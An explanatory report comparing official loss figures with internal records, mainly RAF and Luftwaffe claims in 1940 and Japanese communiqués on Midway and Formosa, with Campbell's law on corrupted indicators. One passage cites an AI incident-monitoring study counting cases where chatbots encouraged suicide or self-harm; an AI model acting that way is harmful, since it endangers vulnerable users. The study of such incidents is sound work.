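# Official loss and incident figures compared with internal records, in war, business and AI development

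## How an official figure can differ from the record behind it

On 15 September 1940, at the height of the Battle of Britain, the Royal Air Force announced that it had destroyed 185 German aircraft that day. A wire report for New Zealand readers, Papers Past's *Record “Bag”*, called this the most severe defeat the Germans had suffered in a single day. German records, which the British could consult only after the war, show a loss of about 60. The British official history's chapter on *The Battle of Britain* accepts the lower number and adds that the loss still strained an air force already worn down by nine weeks of fighting.

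An official figure is a number or account that an army, company or public body gives to the public, investors or a regulator about its own performance. An internal record is what the same organisation wrote down for its own use, such as a loss return, a log or an investigation file. An outside record is evidence that the organisation does not control. For the RAF's claims, the outside record was the enemy air force's paperwork.

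An official figure sometimes differs from the record behind it because somebody lied, but there are at least four other possible causes. A reader who treats every difference as a lie will accuse some honest people and overlook some careful deception.

### Five sources of a gap

The simplest reason an official figure can differ from the record behind it is that people miscount in good faith. In *Citizen Airman 2*, the RAF Museum curator Devitt (2020) retells how nine pilots from five squadrons each claimed the same Dornier bomber, and headquarters logged nine victories.

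A gap can also come from how a figure defines what it counts. British statements during the Battle of Britain typically gave the number of aircraft lost and the number of pilots "saved". Hugh Dowding, who commanded the RAF's fighters, pointed out in a despatch printed in The London Gazette (1946) that many of the saved pilots had wounds or burns that kept them from flying, some of them permanently. The number saved could be correct and still mislead anyone who took it for the number of pilots ready to fight.

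Selective publication leaves out whole results. If a company runs ten trials of a product and publishes only the six that went well, those six results are true but give a false impression of how the product performed overall.

Delay makes a figure wrong only temporarily, but that may be when the figure matters. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, the psychologist Campbell (1979) describes police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. Some departments put off recording a complaint until they had solved the crime. The usual measure of delay is the disclosure lag, the time between when an organisation learns of an event and when it tells the people affected or the public.

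Falsification means writing down something the author knows to be untrue. The same police statistics came close to this. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose work Campbell draws on, believed that many of these confessions were false. A department that records such a confession as a solved crime, knowing it is false, has falsified its figure.

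Definition and selection deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because an auditor who checks the published numbers one by one will find each of them correct. Yet the choice of what to count can change a result enormously. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched a public database of news reports for conversations in which an AI chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. But one entry may describe harm to many people, so they also estimated the number of harms within the entries. That gave two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, a rise of at least five-thousandfold.

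### Measuring the gap

For claims about an enemy there is a simple measure. The claim ratio is the losses claimed for the other side divided by the losses that side recorded. A ratio of 1 means an accurate claim, and anything above 1 an overclaim. For 15 September:

185 ÷ 60 ≈ 3.1

So the RAF claimed roughly three aircraft for each one the Germans lost. The ratio is approximate because historians' counts differ slightly, even with both sides' records available. Devitt gives 183 claimed and 56 lost for the same day, a ratio of 3.3.

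An official figure and the record it is compared with must cover the same day and area and use the same definition of "destroyed". A German bomber that crashed in France on its way home was a German loss, even if no British pilot saw it crash. Dowding conceded in his despatch that two or more fighters sometimes fired at the same aircraft without knowing it. He argued that some of the aircraft listed only as "damaged" or "probably destroyed" must have failed to get home, and that these would balance the double claims. This was a reasonable expectation, but on 15 September there were far too few of these losses to make up the difference.

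Dividing the losses an organisation announced by the losses it recorded gives a similar ratio for its statements about itself. A result below 1 means the organisation understated its losses.

Counts of accidents or other harms are harder to check, since there are no enemy records to compare them with. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of AI incidents combines how much people use the systems, how often use leads to harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report it. In the simplest version, the count is the product of the three. If use doubles and the share of harms that people report also doubles, the count quadruples even though the systems are as dangerous as before. The remedy is to find the denominator, which is the number of uses, trials or hours that produced the reported events, but often nobody has published it.

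### Which way the incentive runs

The claim ratio measures the size of a gap but not its cause. Finding the cause requires asking who benefits. An incentive-driven distortion is a gap that exists because someone benefits from it, rather than because of an honest error.

A military commander looks better if enemy losses are high and his own are low, so he has reason to overstate the first and understate the second. A firm likewise has reason to overstate its results and understate harm. The figures may also be meant for an audience far from the event. In August 1940 the British air minister questioned Dowding about the wide gap between British and German claims because he was worried about its effect on the American people. According to his despatch in The London Gazette, Dowding replied that the Americans would soon find out who was right, because if the German figures were correct, the Germans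 would be in London in a week.

In public programmes, the pressure can build without bad intent. Campbell observed that many worthy causes compete for limited money and that starting anything new takes great effort, so advocates promise more than a programme can deliver. Even a good programme then falls short of its promises, and its managers come to fear measurement. Ten years earlier, in *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) had already argued that a government that commits itself in advance to the success of its reforms "cannot tolerate learning of failure".

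People do not always overstate their own performance, though. Campbell heard rumours that staff in remedial schooling gave the opening test in a way designed to keep scores low, so that the gain at the end would look larger. The rumours may have been wrong, but the logic is sound. The incentive depends on which quantity is rewarded, and a programme judged by improvement can earn more money if its opening scores are low.

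### How small shading compounds

A large gap does not require a large lie. Suppose that a unit destroys 100 enemy vehicles, and that its report passes through four levels of command, each of which adds 10 per cent. The report reads 110 after the first level, 121 after the second, 133 after the third and 146 after the fourth:

100 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 146

Suppose four levels of reporting each add 10 per cent to the enemy's losses and take 10 per cent off the unit's own. If each side truly lost 100, the final report gives about 146 enemy losses and 66 of the unit's own, which turns an even exchange into a victory by more than two to one. Nobody in the chain has done anything that would look outrageous in an inquiry, because a tenth is well within the range of honest doubt about a confused event.

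The result comes from every level shading the figure in the same direction. If two levels had rounded up by a tenth and two had rounded down by a tenth, the reported figure would have been 98. Careless errors tend to cancel, at least in part, over several steps, but errors that serve a shared interest do not.

The example is only arithmetic and does not show how the RAF arrived at its figure. Each of four levels would have had to add about a third to turn 60 into 185 this way. Devitt's account of the Dornier suggests a different cause. Pilots who had each fired at the bomber made duplicate claims, and the intelligence officers allowed the claims and passed them on. The levels above failed to remove this error, but they need not have added any of their own.

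Because of compounding, comparing a public figure with an internal one may not reveal a discrepancy. A general who announces 146 may have a report on his desk that gives the same figure. To find the discrepancy of 46, an investigator has to go down to the unit that filed the first report.

### Telling incentive from error

Motives seldom leave a direct trace, but four tests help to separate a distortion from a mistake.

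The direction of the gap between an official figure and the internal record is the first clue to its cause. If the gap favours the organisation that published the figure, incentive is a possible cause. If the wrong figure embarrasses the organisation, error is more likely. A favourable gap alone is weak evidence of incentive, because some honest mistakes always lean the same way. When several pilots shoot at the same bomber and see it fall, each may claim it, and these duplicate claims always raise the count, whether or not anyone gains from it.

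Errors are more revealing when figures about oneself and figures about others are wrong in opposite directions. A commander has to estimate the enemy's losses from a distance, often through smoke or cloud, but he can count his own by seeing who comes back. Confusion is therefore a better excuse for a wrong figure about the enemy than for one about his own side. Dowding applied this reasoning to the Germans, writing that they may have been deceived about British casualties but knew they were lying about their own. He was hardly a neutral judge, and he wrote before the German files were open to him. In the same passage he called the RAF's claims an honest approximation and "perhaps not far out", which was too generous. He was right to look at the Germans' figures for their own losses, but his accusation needs checking against the German loss returns before anyone repeats it as fact.

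A third test is whether the gap changes when the reward does. This test rests on Campbell's law, set out in 1979, which says that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one example, a schools experiment in Texarkana, in the United States, paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers to the test items. Campbell thought such tests might well be valuable measures under normal teaching. He also noted that in Chicago people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had much more elaborate precautions. He thought they were right to, because jobs and money had long depended on the votes, while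 very little had depended on the census until recently.

The law covers both misreporting, which opens a gap between the figure and the record, and distortion of the work itself, which doesn't. When Soviet planners judged a nail factory by the weight of its output, they got the largest nails, and when they judged it by the number of items, they got the smallest. The figure could match the factory's books exactly, with nobody misreporting anything, and still be useless as a guide to whether the country had the nails it needed. Another weakness of using a change of reward as a test is that rewards rarely change alone. A new bonus tends to arrive with new managers and new forms, any of which might also change the figure.

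The last test, whether the author knew at the time that the figure was wrong, comes closest to proving deliberate misstatement. It requires a dated document, such as a memo, draft or log entry, showing that the organisation had the right number before it released the wrong one. No such document has settled the question against the RAF. Devitt reports that the air minister, Philip Noel-Baker, told the House of Commons in 1947 that Fighter Command had made its claims in good faith. Dowding's despatch is consistent with this. He knew that double claims happened but misjudged how many there were.

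Failing to check a figure falls somewhere between knowing it is wrong and not knowing. The historian Alfred Price, from whom Devitt takes the Dornier case, held that the RAF had neither the time nor the resources to research its pilots' claims in the middle of the battle. That seems a fair defence for an air force under daily attack. An organisation that had months to check a figure, and a reason to prefer the unchecked one, would have a weaker defence, even if no memo showed that it knew the figure was wrong.

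### The limits of internal records

These comparisons all rely on the internal record, which can also be inaccurate because the people who write it answer to superiors. If a police officer leaves a complaint out of the log, the record is wrong before anyone computes an official figure from it. Campbell noted that such evasions are hard to catch because no independent record of the complaints exists. When the official figure and the internal record agree, it may only be because the same pressure affected both.

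The German loss returns deserve more trust than that, probably because squadrons needed them to be accurate. A squadron could hardly ask for a replacement for an aircraft it hadn't reported missing. With any record, it helps to ask what it was used for and whether an error would have hurt the people who kept it.

Records also omit whatever nobody detected. Dowding warned in The London Gazette that radar estimates of the number of aircraft in a raid were sometimes wrong by three or four hundred per cent, and that on days of heavy fighting complete formations may have escaped recorded observation. Even honest reporting could not have put such formations on file. Mengesha and colleagues find the same weakness in public collections of AI incidents, where readers easily mistake sparse or missing data for an absence of harm. Most entries come from news reports, so the collections favour sudden,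 dramatic events described in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harm. The researchers therefore treat the recorded number as a minimum. They advise analysts to give no estimate when experts cannot agree on the true figure or can narrow it only to a range wider than a factor of a hundred.

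## Aircraft claimed and aircraft lost in the Battle of Britain

In the summer of 1940, the BBC could broadcast a British fighter pilot's claim within hours. On 21 August, a member of the House of Commons asked the air minister, Archibald Sinclair, how the RAF checked its figures. Hansard (1940) records his answer that the station's intelligence officer questioned each pilot on his return, waited until every report was in, and then questioned again any pilot whose account left a doubt.

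The RAF sorted claims against enemy aircraft into three categories. "Certainly destroyed" meant that someone had seen the aircraft hit the ground or the sea, break up in the air or go down in flames. "Probably destroyed" meant that it had left the fight in such a bad state that it was bound to be lost. "Damaged" covered lesser harm, such as stopped engines or a dropped undercarriage. Each squadron sent its three totals to its group headquarters, which passed them through Fighter Command, the RAF's home-defence force, to the Air Ministry. The Ministry published only the figures for aircraft "certainly destroyed".

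The rules for claims were strict about what a pilot had to have seen. Sergeant William Rolls of 72 Squadron, whose combat report appears in the RAF Museum's *15 September 1940* (2015), fired at a Messerschmitt for two or three seconds and saw a big black patch open on its fuselage. He last saw it in a dive, before a second Messerschmitt came down on him and forced him to turn away. Under Sinclair's definitions that was a probable at most, so the evening communiqué should have left it out.

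But Sinclair described no step for checking whether another squadron had claimed the same aircraft. Group headquarters was the obvious place for such a check. According to Devitt, a squadron leader and a flight lieutenant there had to collate every claim that arrived by seven in the evening, in time for vetting and the nine o'clock news.

### Two honest claims for one aircraft

Nine pilots claimed the same Dornier on 15 September. Hurricanes of 310 (Czechoslovak) Squadron had attacked it over London. By the time Sergeant Ray Holmes of 504 Squadron attacked it, two of its crew were dead and the others had bailed out. Holmes had no ammunition left, so he flew his Hurricane through its tail, and the bomber broke up and fell at Victoria Station. Any pilot who had hit it earlier could truthfully say that he had fired at a Dornier and that it had crashed.

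Duplicates of this kind multiply as more fighters join in, even if every pilot stays as careful as before. Suppose that *n* fighters each bring down a bomber, or believe they do, and that each picks its target at random from a formation of *m*. The expected number of different bombers hit is

m × (1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ)

With 100 bombers and 10 successful fighters, an average of 9.6 bombers are lost for 10 claims, so the claims are almost exact. With 100 fighters, 63 bombers are lost for 100 claims, and with 200 fighters, 87 are lost for 200 claims, a claim ratio of 2.3. Real pilots probably attacked the same bomber more often than this, since a bomber trailing smoke behind its formation is an easy target for every fighter nearby.

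The figures the British government published after the war fit the pattern. Hansard's *Battle of Britain enemy losses* compares the RAF's claims with German records for each phase of the battle. The ratios are this report's own calculations.

| Phase (1940) | RAF claims | German aircraft destroyed | Claim ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July–7 August | 188 | 192 | 1.0 |
| 8–23 August | 755 | 403 | 1.9 |
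| 24 August–6 September | 643 | 378 | 1.7 |
| 7–30 September | 846 | 435 | 1.9 |
| October | 260 | 325 | 0.8 |
| Whole battle | 2,692 | 1,733 | 1.6 |

(The online text has 430 for the second phase, but only 403 makes the column add up.)

The claims were almost exactly right in July, when the forces engaged were small, and too low in October. Dowding had argued that damaged bombers that never got home would balance the double claims. In those two phases, they equalled or outnumbered them. The RAF also did not count aircraft brought down by pilots who failed to return, as Sinclair pointed out. These undercounts probably occurred throughout, and the double claims far outnumbered them only in the big battles.

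Some commanders wanted to fight bigger battles using the "big wing", a single formation of 50 or 60 fighters. Group Captain Tom Gleave said at a symposium, published as *The Battle Re-Thought* (edited by Probert and Cox, 1991), that the big wing inevitably multiplied claims and distorted the measure of success. Anyone who judged tactics by the number of claims would therefore have favoured the formation that produced the most duplicate claims.

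### The busiest days

Daily figures vary more than the phase totals. The British claims below are official figures reprinted in September 1940 by *Notes on the War News*, a New Zealand newspaper column (Papers Past). The German claims come from Luftwaffe situation reports. *A Comparative Analysis of RAF and Luftwaffe Intelligence*, by Cox, head of the RAF's Air Historical Branch, compares them with British losses.

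| Date (1940) | Claimed by | Claimed | Other side's loss | Claim ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–19 August | Germans | 644 | 141 | 4.6 |
| 15 August | British | 180 | 75 | 2.4 |
| 18 August | British | 144 | 69 | 2.1 |
| 3 September | Germans | 61 | 14 | 4.4 |
| 11 September | British | 89 | 25 | 3.6 |
| 15 September | British | 185 | about 60 | 3.1 |
| 15 September | Germans | 78 | 29 | 2.7 |

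Loss figures depend on what counts as a loss. For 18 August, the RAF Museum's *The Hardest Day* gives 69 German aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond repair and 68 British aircraft lost, only 31 of them in air combat. A German claim of fighters shot down looks more than twice as inflated when compared with 31 losses rather than 68. Cox's figure of 141 for the eight days around 18 August probably also uses a narrow definition, since otherwise that day alone would account for nearly half of it.

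The 185 aircraft claimed for 15 September comprised 176 credited to fighters and nine to anti-aircraft guns, according to Pen and Sword Books' *WWII*. By late September, an air marshal had told the press that later reports raised the total by about 50. This first public revision made the figure less accurate and would put the claim ratio near 4.

The announced British losses were somewhat too low. On 11 September the public figures were 89 German aircraft lost and 24 British. The official history's chapter on *The Battle of Britain* gives 25 German losses and 29 for Fighter Command. By those figures, the RAF lost more aircraft than it destroyed on a day that newspaper readers took for a victory of almost four to one. For 7 and 9 September, the announced British losses were 22 and 13, against 28 and 19 in the official history.

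It is a warning sign when a side's figures overstate enemy losses and also understate its own. Here the RAF's own losses were understated by between a sixth and a third. The evening deadline may explain much of this, since a Hurricane missing at seven o'clock might have landed safely at another airfield, so it could not yet be counted as lost. The newspaper was still printing the low figures more than two weeks later, though it may have just kept the first announcements.

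### What the Air Ministry knew

Sinclair told the Commons in August that pilots' reports tended towards understatement. When a member asked whether the public could dismiss the German figures as propaganda, he said it safely could. According to Cox's figures, the defences claimed 501 aircraft as certainly destroyed between 8 and 16 August, but the Germans lost only 283. Sinclair had reasons to want the higher number, including worry about American opinion, but there is no sign that he had seen a lower count when he spoke.

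On 13 October 1940 the Air Ministry's intelligence branch, Air Intelligence, noted in a minute that the defences had claimed 2,091 German aircraft between 8 August and 2 October. The branch could identify only 837 from wreckage and intercepted German radio traffic. The true German loss was about 1,300, so the branch's count was much closer than the claims.

The staff wrote about the shortcomings of the sources for their wreck count but never asked whether the pilots were overclaiming, and Cox found no evidence that anyone acted on the minute. Their doubts about the sources were partly justified, because many damaged bombers came down in the sea or in France, where British officers could not inspect them. According to the official history, only 18 of the 28 German aircraft lost on 9 September crashed on land or within sight of the coast. A wreck count was therefore bound to be too low, but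 it would have had to miss three of every five aircraft lost for the pilots' claims to be right.

Historians disagree about how much blame this deserves. Edward Thomas, a historian of wartime intelligence who spoke at the same symposium as Gleave, said that Air Intelligence suspected the claims but had no means of correcting them. Cox thinks the British had at least some of the tools for a proper analysis and chose not to use them. The October minute supports Cox, at least for that date. Its writers had both totals and could have told ministers that the true figure lay between 837 and 2,091. That was careless, and perhaps showed reluctance to question the pilots, but it does not prove that anyone knew the published figures were false. The minute also came after the worst weeks of overclaiming. The claims for October were too low, so the ministry did not go on issuing inflated daily figures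 once it had this evidence.

The method of counting claims stayed the same, and this did harm in 1941, when Fighter Command began sending fighters over France. Vincent Orange, another speaker at the symposium, put the overclaiming there at more than seven to one, while the RAF lost more than four fighters for each German one it shot down. Fighter Command believed it was winning. It could no longer check claims against wrecks in Kent, and the commanders who had pressed for the offensive had a strong motive to believe it was working.

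### German scores and the last fifty Spitfires

Dowding called the German claims "ludicrous" in his despatch, but on 15 September the German ratio of claims to losses was lower than the British one. His complaint fits the figures for a longer period better. Cox gives German claims for five days between 24 August and 3 September, which total 273 aircraft against 90 lost, a ratio of 3.0. The RAF's ratio for the phase containing those days was 1.7.

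German pilots had more to gain from a high score. *Claims* (Beale, 2022) uses messages that the British deciphered at the time to show how the Luftwaffe, the German air force, awarded medals according to the number of victories claimed. In the summer of 1940 it also promoted high scorers to command units. On 11 September one fighter wing received an urgent order to list every airman's score for Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander. Ten days later Werner Mölders received one of the highest German decorations for his fortieth victory. The historian Horst Boog told the symposium that Göring had also put younger, more daring men in place of fighter commanders who showed too little fighting spirit.

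German pilots were fighting over enemy territory, where they could not inspect a wreck or stay to watch an aircraft fall, and this probably explains part of the difference between 3.0 and 1.7. The RAF did far worse than 3.0 when it fought under the same handicap in 1941. Some German units also corrected their claims, and one reduced its total from 70 victories to 60. The prospect of medals must have made pilots readier to claim and officers slower to object, but these figures are not enough to tell how much.

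Dowding was right that the Germans were lying about their own losses. According to Hansard, the High Command's communiqués admitted 896 aircraft destroyed during the battle, while its records contain 1,733. Late reports cannot explain why nearly half the losses were left out over almost four months. But British commentary was sometimes less accurate than the German figures. In October 1940 a London commentator, reported in the Evening Post's *British Losses* (1940), ridiculed the Germans for admitting only 107 losses over 7, 15 and 27 September, when the British figures added up to 417. The official history gives more than 40 for the first of those days and about 60 for the second, and Gleave put the Luftwaffe's worst day of the battle at 75. The true total for the three days can therefore hardly have been above 180, which is much closer to 107 than to 417.

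The false claims about British losses did more damage because German commanders based their plans on them. In July, Luftwaffe intelligence under "Beppo" Schmid estimated that Fighter Command had about 900 fighters, roughly 30 per cent too many. Schmid then subtracted the claimed victories. Subtracting the claims for 12–19 August alone would reduce 900 to 256, whereas subtracting the real losses would leave 759. He also estimated British production at 180 to 300 fighters a month, when the factories were building 450 to 500. According to Boog, this method produced an estimate of 150 to 300 aircraft remaining in Fighter Command by early September.

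Schmid also worked in Göring's ministerial office and had a reputation for making his reports palatable to him. Luftwaffe signals intelligence had more accurate numbers, and at a conference in The Hague in early September, Field Marshal Hugo Sperrle estimated that the British had 1,000 aircraft. But Field Marshal Albert Kesselring insisted that Fighter Command was finished, and his view prevailed. On 7 September the Luftwaffe turned from the airfields to London, expecting to draw up the last British fighters and destroy them. Boog warns that few documents survive to explain the decision, and that Hitler's anger over British raids on Berlin also played a part. German crews flying to London on 15 September believed, Devitt reports, that the RAF was down to its last 50 fighters, but more than 250 met the first raid.

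British overclaiming did comparatively little harm in 1940. Air Intelligence overestimated German reserves so much that the Luftwaffe did not look close to defeat even on the inflated claims, and Dowding kept conserving his squadrons.

### The correction of 1947

Dowding submitted his despatch, *The Battle of Britain*, in August 1941. The Air Ministry published it in September 1946 with its judgement that the claims were perhaps not far out. On 14 May 1947 the air minister, Philip Noel-Baker, gave the Commons the German figures in reply to a question from an MP named Keeling. The government had shown the details to newspapers in confidence two days earlier, and the Daily Telegraph broke the embargo.

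Noel-Baker answered frankly, but he presented the figures in a way that favoured the RAF. He began with 2,376 German aircraft "put out of action", then split them into 1,733 destroyed and 643 damaged. The RAF's claim of 2,692 is 13 per cent higher than the combined figure. However, the RAF had claimed those aircraft as destroyed and counted damaged aircraft separately, so the fair comparison is with 1,733, which the claim exceeds by 55 per cent. Keeling had also asked about the biggest days of the battle, but the table that Noel-Baker circulated covers only the five phases and gives no corrected figure for 15 September.

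The German figures came from records the Luftwaffe kept for its own use. ibiblio's *References to Unpublished Sources*, which reproduces the official history's notes, lists files of the German Air Ministry's quartermaster general held by the Air Historical Branch. Cox cautions that the German records have gaps and inconsistencies, which is one reason counts for a single day still differ by a few aircraft.

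The corrected total did not show how many aircraft each group of pilots had destroyed. When an MP asked in June 1947 how many the Polish airmen had destroyed, Noel-Baker could answer only that Polish pilots had claimed 203 (Hansard, 1947). The records of aircraft destroyed did not give the nationality of the pilots responsible.

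## Japanese communiqués from Midway to Formosa

In June 1942 the Japanese navy tried to capture Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, and lost four aircraft carriers. Inoue (2010), in *陸軍による海戦情報入手とその後の意志決定*, a study of how the Japanese army learned about naval battles, reports that the official communiqué from Imperial General Headquarters, the joint army and navy command in Tokyo, admitted the loss of two. Senior officers in Tokyo knew that this figure was false, whereas the RAF's staff probably believed the figures they published in 1940.

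The fleet had radioed the news, almost ship by ship, to the Navy General Staff, which planned the navy's operations. On 6 June the navy's planners called in their army counterparts and told them that all four carriers had sunk. One of the army officers, Kumao Imoto, recorded this in his log. The army's leaders received a formal notice the next day, and Shinichi Tanaka, who directed the army's operations, wrote in his diary that Japan's mastery of the Pacific had collapsed.

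Very few other soldiers heard the truth. At the Army General Staff, only the chief, his deputy, the department heads and the operations section were allowed to know. At the Army Ministry, only the minister (Hideki Tojo, who was also prime minister), his deputy and one bureau chief were. Shunroku Hata, a former army minister who now commanded Japan's armies in China, was not among them. He received a report on 8 July, a month after the battle, and wrote in his diary that Japan had lost two carriers.

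The two staffs sent the army troops meant to occupy Midway to Guam instead of home, mainly to keep the secret, in Inoue's view. Wartime secrecy can be a good reason to withhold a figure, but the Americans had sunk the ships and presumably knew more about the battle than Hata did.

The concealment did limited harm to planning, because the few men who made the main decisions had the correct figure, but it misled later historians. Many army officers who had never heard the truth assumed that the navy had hidden it from the army, and this became the standard account after the war. Inoue uses diaries from the time to show that these officers' own superiors had kept it from them.

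### Night attacks off Formosa

In October 1944 the American Third Fleet, with 17 carriers, raided Formosa, now Taiwan, to weaken Japanese air power before an invasion of the Philippines. Vice Admiral Shigeru Fukudome commanded the Japanese air forces in the battle and later described it for the U.S. Naval Institute. His large daylight formations mostly failed to find the American ships. Nearly all the attacks that reached them came from the T Attack Force, a unit based in southern Japan and trained to fly at night and in typhoons. It sent out about 30 aircraft a night.

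Half of this unit came from the army. The navy normally expected at least three years of training before a pilot attacked ships at night, but the army crews had trained over the sea for two to six months. Fukudome wrote that virtually none of them could tell one type of warship from another. The navy crews were not much better, and many had never seen a submarine.

In the dark, these crews mistook destroyers for cruisers, battleships for carriers, and the flash of American guns for hits. Several crews might attack the same ship and each report it as a different one. The same duplication had inflated the RAF's claims, but here there was no wreck to inspect the next morning. When the crews landed, their commander questioned them closely and passed on what they said. Fukudome admitted that the staff then added the claims together, because they had no firm grounds for rejecting any but the obvious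 duplicates.

Yamada (2006), in *昭和天皇と軍事情報*, a study of the military reports that reached Emperor Hirohito, traces how the figures passed up the chain of command. On 13 October, headquarters could report to the Emperor only two ships sunk and two damaged, all of unknown type. At 5.48 p.m. on the 14th, Captain Shuzo Kuno, who commanded the T Attack Force, reported six to eight carriers sunk on the 12th and three to five on the 13th. Seven hours later the Combined Fleet, which commanded the navy's fighting forces, adopted the same numbers as its official finding and sent them to Tokyo.

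Headquarters staff knew that front-line claims ran high and had waited for the Combined Fleet's report because they assumed that officers there had checked the claims. But Yamada found that the Combined Fleet had exaggerated some of them further, reporting a carrier or battleship sunk where the unit had reported a ship "damaged, type unknown".

The total looked too large even to headquarters, so the staff changed some doubtful sinkings to damage. On 16 October they told the Emperor that the navy had sunk ten American carriers and damaged six. Five days earlier, naval intelligence had estimated that the Americans had 16 carriers in the area, so the staff had in effect capped the claims at the estimated number of carriers. The public communiqué of the same day listed 11 sunk and six damaged, a total of one more than the estimate.

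| October 1944 | Figure | Carriers sunk | Carriers sunk or damaged | All ships sunk or damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th | Report to the Emperor | 1, probably | 2, probably | 4 |
| 14th | T Attack Force | 9–13 | 9–13 | no total |
| 16th | Report to the Emperor | 10 | 16 | 40 |
| 16th | Communiqué | 11 | 17 | 40 |
| 19th | Headquarters announcement | – | 19 | 57 |
| 12th–15th | American record | 0 | 2 | 6 |

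The figures for 19 October come from the historian C. Vann Woodward, in a passage reprinted in Far Outliers' *Japan's Great Naval Victory, 1944* (2019). He also writes that headquarters had claimed 53 ships by the 15th, which does not fit Yamada's total of 40 for the 16th. Broadcasts at the time were also inconsistent, and *Great American Air Victories* (1944), a New Zealand newspaper report, mentions Japanese claims ranging from 40 to 52 ships.

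### The American ships

The Americans lost no ships. Yamada lists two carriers, three cruisers and a destroyer as damaged, and neither carrier was badly damaged. The two seriously damaged ships were the cruisers Canberra and Houston. According to History of War's *Battle off Formosa, 12-16 October 1944*, Japanese aircraft torpedoed Canberra on the 13th and Houston on the 14th, and hit Houston again on the 16th while it was under tow. Both cruisers reached safety.

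The Japanese communiqué of 16 October claimed 40 ships sunk or damaged, and the one of 19 October claimed 57. The actual number was 6, so the claims were about 6.7 and 9.5 times the actual number. No ratio can be calculated for sinkings alone because no ships were sunk. The RAF's claim ratio on its worst days in 1940 was below 4.

American announcements about the ships were accurate but slow. On 17 October, about four days after the attack on Canberra, the Pacific Fleet's headquarters, CINCPAC (1944), said that torpedoes had hit two medium-sized ships and that no carrier or battleship had suffered significant damage. The Americans had reason to wait, because the two crippled ships were still within range of Japanese aircraft and their commander, Admiral William Halsey, was using them as bait for Japanese warships. On the 19th the fleet released a message in which Halsey said he had salvaged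 all the ships that Radio Tokyo had reported sunk and was "retiring toward the enemy".

The Americans were less reliable about aircraft. CINCPAC claimed about 915 Japanese aircraft destroyed between 9 and 15 October. Fukudome counted about 330 lost, though his count covers a smaller area, and History of War puts the Japanese loss at over 600.

### A rule of thumb that failed

Some Japanese officers distrusted the claims. In October 1945 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (USSBS), which questioned Japanese commanders after the war, interviewed Fukudome's operations officer. In the transcript, *Interrogation Nav 44, Commander Moriyoshi Yamaguchi* (1945), Yamaguchi said he had seen nothing himself and had relied on the crews' reports, "but they like to boost it up". He remembered a published total of about 30 ships and thought the real total was about ten, including five carriers.

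Even this sceptical estimate was badly wrong. The interviewer also warned that Yamaguchi sometimes seemed to invent answers to be helpful, and that many of his statistics were unreliable. However, Fukudome independently wrote that he had also divided the claims by three, based on his own study of earlier battles, and that the true result was less than a tenth.

Dividing claims by three works only if false claims rise and fall with real ones. Off Formosa there were very few real hits, but the crews still saw flashes in the dark and could report each one as a ship hit. A staff that divided every report by three would still have concluded that the navy had crippled several carriers.

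Fukudome's correction also had no effect on the communiqué. He was in Formosa and Kuno was in Japan, and Kuno radioed his results to the Combined Fleet and Tokyo at the same time as to Fukudome. Fukudome wrote that he recognised the exaggeration instantly, but he does not mention telling Tokyo. He was defending his own record after the war, so this claim needs some caution.

### Error or invention?

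Yamada concludes that headquarters did not make up the victory. The first report to the Emperor was too vague to be a deliberate invention, and the later private and public totals differed only in the types of ship. Insiders had a true figure for Midway while everyone else was given a false one, but in the first days after Formosa the insiders were relying on false figures too.

Incentives probably made the error more likely. Fukudome thought that airmen exaggerated out of a desire for fame. Yamaguchi described a reward introduced later that month for suicide pilots, under which a man who sank a carrier was promoted two grades. The reward still tempted pilots to attack carriers after their commanders had ordered them to attack transports. He mentions no such reward at Formosa, so it cannot explain the claims there, but crews would have known without one that carriers were the most valued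 targets.

Everyone who handled the figure also welcomed it. A search plane reported a carrier and two battleships almost stopped in the water and leaking oil, with 11 destroyers around them. Officers who already believed in the victory saw this as proof, but the ships were probably the group towing Canberra and Houston, misidentified once again.

Honest error is a less convincing explanation after 16 October, when Fukudome's search planes found that the American fleet had suffered only slight damage. Vice Admiral Kiyohide Shima, who had left Japan with seven ships to finish off the survivors, turned back that afternoon after search planes located two of the four American carrier groups. Yet the announced total rose from 40 to 57 on the 19th. It included 19 carriers, which would have been every carrier in the intelligence estimate, including two or three small ones that supplied the others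 with aircraft.

None of this proves that the officers who wrote the announcement had seen the search reports. But they had three days to ask for them, and they didn't face a nightly news deadline as the RAF did.

By then a correction would also have embarrassed the throne. The Emperor had said on 16 October that he wished to commend the forces for their great victory, and he did so on the 21st. That day Admiral Soemu Toyoda, the Combined Fleet commander who had ordered the failed pursuit, told his forces that the campaign had opened favourably. Japanese radio had announced that the victory had delayed the invasion of the Philippines by at least two months, but the Americans landed on the island of Leyte on 20 October, within days of the broadcast.

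### The decision to fight on Leyte

The Japanese army had planned to fight its main battle for the Philippines on Luzon, the largest island. After Formosa, it decided to fight on Leyte instead. Troops there would need reinforcements by sea, and convoys had a reasonable chance of arriving only if the American carriers were gone or badly weakened. A false count of sunk carriers was therefore directly relevant to that decision.

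Yamada holds that the navy's announcement misled the army into the change. A diary kept by the Army General Staff's war planners supports him. Its entry for 15 October lists 9 to 13 carriers as sunk, exactly the T Attack Force's claim. Three days later headquarters activated its plan to defend the Philippines. After the war, one former army officer blamed the navy for the whole defeat in the Philippines, because it had reported that the American carriers were annihilated. Another named poor communication between the two services as a main cause.

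Inoue disputes that the army was still uninformed when the decision became final. From 23 to 26 October the two navies fought the Battle of Leyte Gulf, and the Japanese again lost four carriers. This time, too, the navy announced large successes, but it gave the army's leaders a much lower count. On 26 October it told them it had sunk four or five carriers, mostly small converted ones. The Americans had lost three, so the navy's private claim was 1.3 to 1.7 times the actual number.

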